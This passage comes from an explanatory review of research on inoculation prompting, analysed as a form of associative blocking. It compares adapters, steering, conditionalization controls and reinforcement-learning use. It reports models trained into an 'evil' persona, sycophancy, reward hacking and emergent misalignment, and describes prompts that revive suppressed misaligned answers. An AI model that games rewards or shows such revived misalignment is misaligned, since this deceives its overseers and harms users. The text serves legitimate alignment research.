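Suppose an answer in Spanish has a probability of 0.8 in the training data and 0.01 under the starting model. With β = 1, its implicit reward is log 80, or 4.4. If the instruction raises the answer's probability under the starting model to 0.4, then A is log 40, or 3.7, and the remaining reward is only 0.7. An answer that the instruction does not make more likely keeps its full reward.

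The derivation describes what the model should learn to do while the instruction is present, but not how much of this learning carries over once the instruction is removed (the factor k in the earlier formula).

Bhalla and colleagues also apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(βΔ + λ(A⁺ − A⁻))

Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. A⁺ and A⁻ are the instruction's contributions to the two answers, and λ weights them. At the start Δ is zero, so the error under ordinary DPO is 0.5. If the added term is 3, the error falls to 0.05. Putting the instruction in the prompt would not lower the starting error, because DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting state, and Δ still starts at zero if both receive the instruction.

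Developers could similarly add a fixed bonus for the longer answer when training a reward model, then remove it after training. But this would not help if the longer answer were correct in every pair. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example of blocking, a bonus of 4 would leave length and correctness each with a weight of 0.15 after 10 units of training, instead of 1.45. The bonus blocks both features equally because they predict the same outcome, the preference label. Spanish and capitals are easier to separate because they are two different outcomes, each with its own error. The bonus can favour correctness only if the longer answer is wrong in some pairs, so developers would still need decorrelated data.

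Results are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of a Llama model's training examples to teach it habits such as mentioning goblins. Inoculation prompting reduced these habits, as did three other methods based on explaining away. But when they tried to stop a real preference dataset from weakening the model's refusals of harmful requests, inoculation prompting did not consistently help, and they left it out of the reported comparison. Subtracting a measured score for the unwanted behaviour from the reward worked better.

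### Adapters and steering

An instruction can account for little of the unwanted behaviour in the training data if the model cannot or will not show that behaviour when asked. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove. They first train the adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

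These stages follow Kamin's design closely. The first adapter is trained alone to produce the outcome, stays in place during joint training, and is removed for the test. Because it is frozen, it cannot absorb any of the new learning, whereas an instruction can.

In one experiment, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that the model could not write on request. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

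Across nine experiments, the basic adapter on average suppressed unwanted behaviour more than inoculation prompting did, but preserved less of the wanted behaviour. The margins of error were wide. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, so the effect depended on what the adapter had learned. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection but weakened the wanted behaviour.

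Preventative steering pushes the model's internal activations towards the unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with inoculation prompting on data that taught a Qwen model an "evil" persona. The model's evil score was 91.9 out of 100 after ordinary training, 31.5 with inoculation prompting and 37.5 with preventative steering.

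The two methods differed more when the model was already evil before the protected training began. Compared with further ordinary training, steering lowered the score by 61 points and inoculation prompting by only 0.7. Blocking would produce the inoculation result, because removing the error prevents new learning without erasing what the model has already learned. Steering is more like overexpectation, because it can make the model show more of the trait than the training data does, which reverses the error and weakens the trait.

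Grant and colleagues also measured how strongly the training signal pushed the model's activations in the evil direction. The push was 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with prompts that asked for evil answers. Inoculation prompts also made the training answers easier to predict. Both results fit the blocking account. However, inoculation prompting still protected the model when the researchers removed the part of the signal in the evil direction, so the smaller push is not the full explanation.

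### Conditionalization

An instruction may restrict where the model shows what it learns, without reducing what it learns. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If every training example contains the same prompt, the model can tie everything it learns to that prompt, regardless of the prompt's content. Removing the prompt then weakens both wanted and unwanted traits. Conditionalization corresponds to the irrelevant instruction in the calculation at the start of this section.

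To separate the two explanations, researchers can train another copy of the model on the same responses with a fixed but irrelevant prompt, then test both copies without their training prompts. If the irrelevant prompt protects against the unwanted trait just as well, the request contributed nothing. If only the request protects against it, and the wanted trait remains intact, conditionalization cannot explain the result. Kamin's rats that were trained with both cues from the start served the same purpose, because the noise was present during their training but did not yet predict the shock.

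Controls that use irrelevant prompts have given conflicting results. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, random sentences preserved 97% of the evil score and neutral instructions 95%, which suggests that conditionalization had little effect. But Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant prompts clearly suppressed some traits in five of their seven setups. In the Spanish-and-capitals setup, irrelevant prompts instead made the model show both habits more in new conversations. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts protected much less than requests did.

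The test prompts may explain part of the disagreement. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) between training and testing, evil scores also fell for several models trained with irrelevant prompts or vectors. A fair comparison should therefore change the surrounding prompt equally for every model.

As a second control, Riché and Warncke reworded each inoculation prompt thousands of ways, so that every example still asked for the behaviour but the wording varied. This should weaken conditionalization on a fixed prompt but leave blocking intact. In most setups the wanted trait recovered, which suggests that the fixed wording had been suppressing it. The unwanted trait often recovered too, and in the insecure-code setup the protection against it disappeared.

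Using even a few different wordings can weaken the protection. For excessive agreement with users, Grant and colleagues measured an average trait score of 5.6 after training with a single fixed prompt, 41.1 with three prompts used at random, and 94.1 with no protection. If the three prompts elicited the trait as strongly as the single prompts did, blocking from the start of training would predict similar protection in both cases.

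Conditionalization therefore probably accounts for part of the effect, and its share varies with the task. The rewording results are not decisive, because a model may also need to see one wording repeatedly before it firmly connects the request with the behaviour. Riché and Warncke ran only one random seed per condition. They conclude that when inoculation prompting works well, most of the effect still comes from what the prompt asks for.

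They also identify a third possibility, in which a prompt that asks for all the behaviour in the training responses, both wanted and unwanted, leaves almost no error, so the model learns very little. This would look like a success in an experiment that measured only the unwanted behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning and leaks

The first two papers tested only supervised fine-tuning on given responses. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so a prompt that asks for cheating can also make it cheat more often during training. To avoid this, Wichers and colleagues suggest generating each response under the ordinary prompt and adding the request to cheat only when updating the model.

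Developers already use the method in reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Riché and colleagues cite a result from production training in which the method cut emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% (reward hacking means earning reward through unintended shortcuts). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that the method only partly protects against reward hacking itself.

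The suppressed behaviour can also return. Riché and colleagues tested models trained with inoculation prompts on new prompts that did not ask for misbehaviour. Some negated the training prompt, as in "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", some copied its sentence structure with unrelated adjectives, and some used the word "evil" in a harmless statement. All three kinds brought back misaligned answers. The basic inoculation adapter produced no new leaks of this kind, probably because developers remove the cue and users cannot type anything equivalent.

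Leaks are evidence against blocking as a complete explanation. If the instruction had left no error to learn from, the model would have learned nothing new about the behaviour, and a negated instruction would have no more effect than it did before training. The leaks show that the model did learn the behaviour and tied it to features of the training prompt, including its wording.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar leaks with an invented token instead of an ordinary request. Negating the prompt, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between random seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revived a behaviour put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training.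 This similarity predicted leaks better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

Counterexamples may reduce the leaks. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples, without the unwanted behaviour, to the training data. Some have neutral or unrelated prompts, and others have prompts that negate the inoculation instruction. In conditioning terms, the instruction's words then sometimes appear without the outcome, so the model has to learn which instructions ask for the behaviour instead of responding to anything similar.
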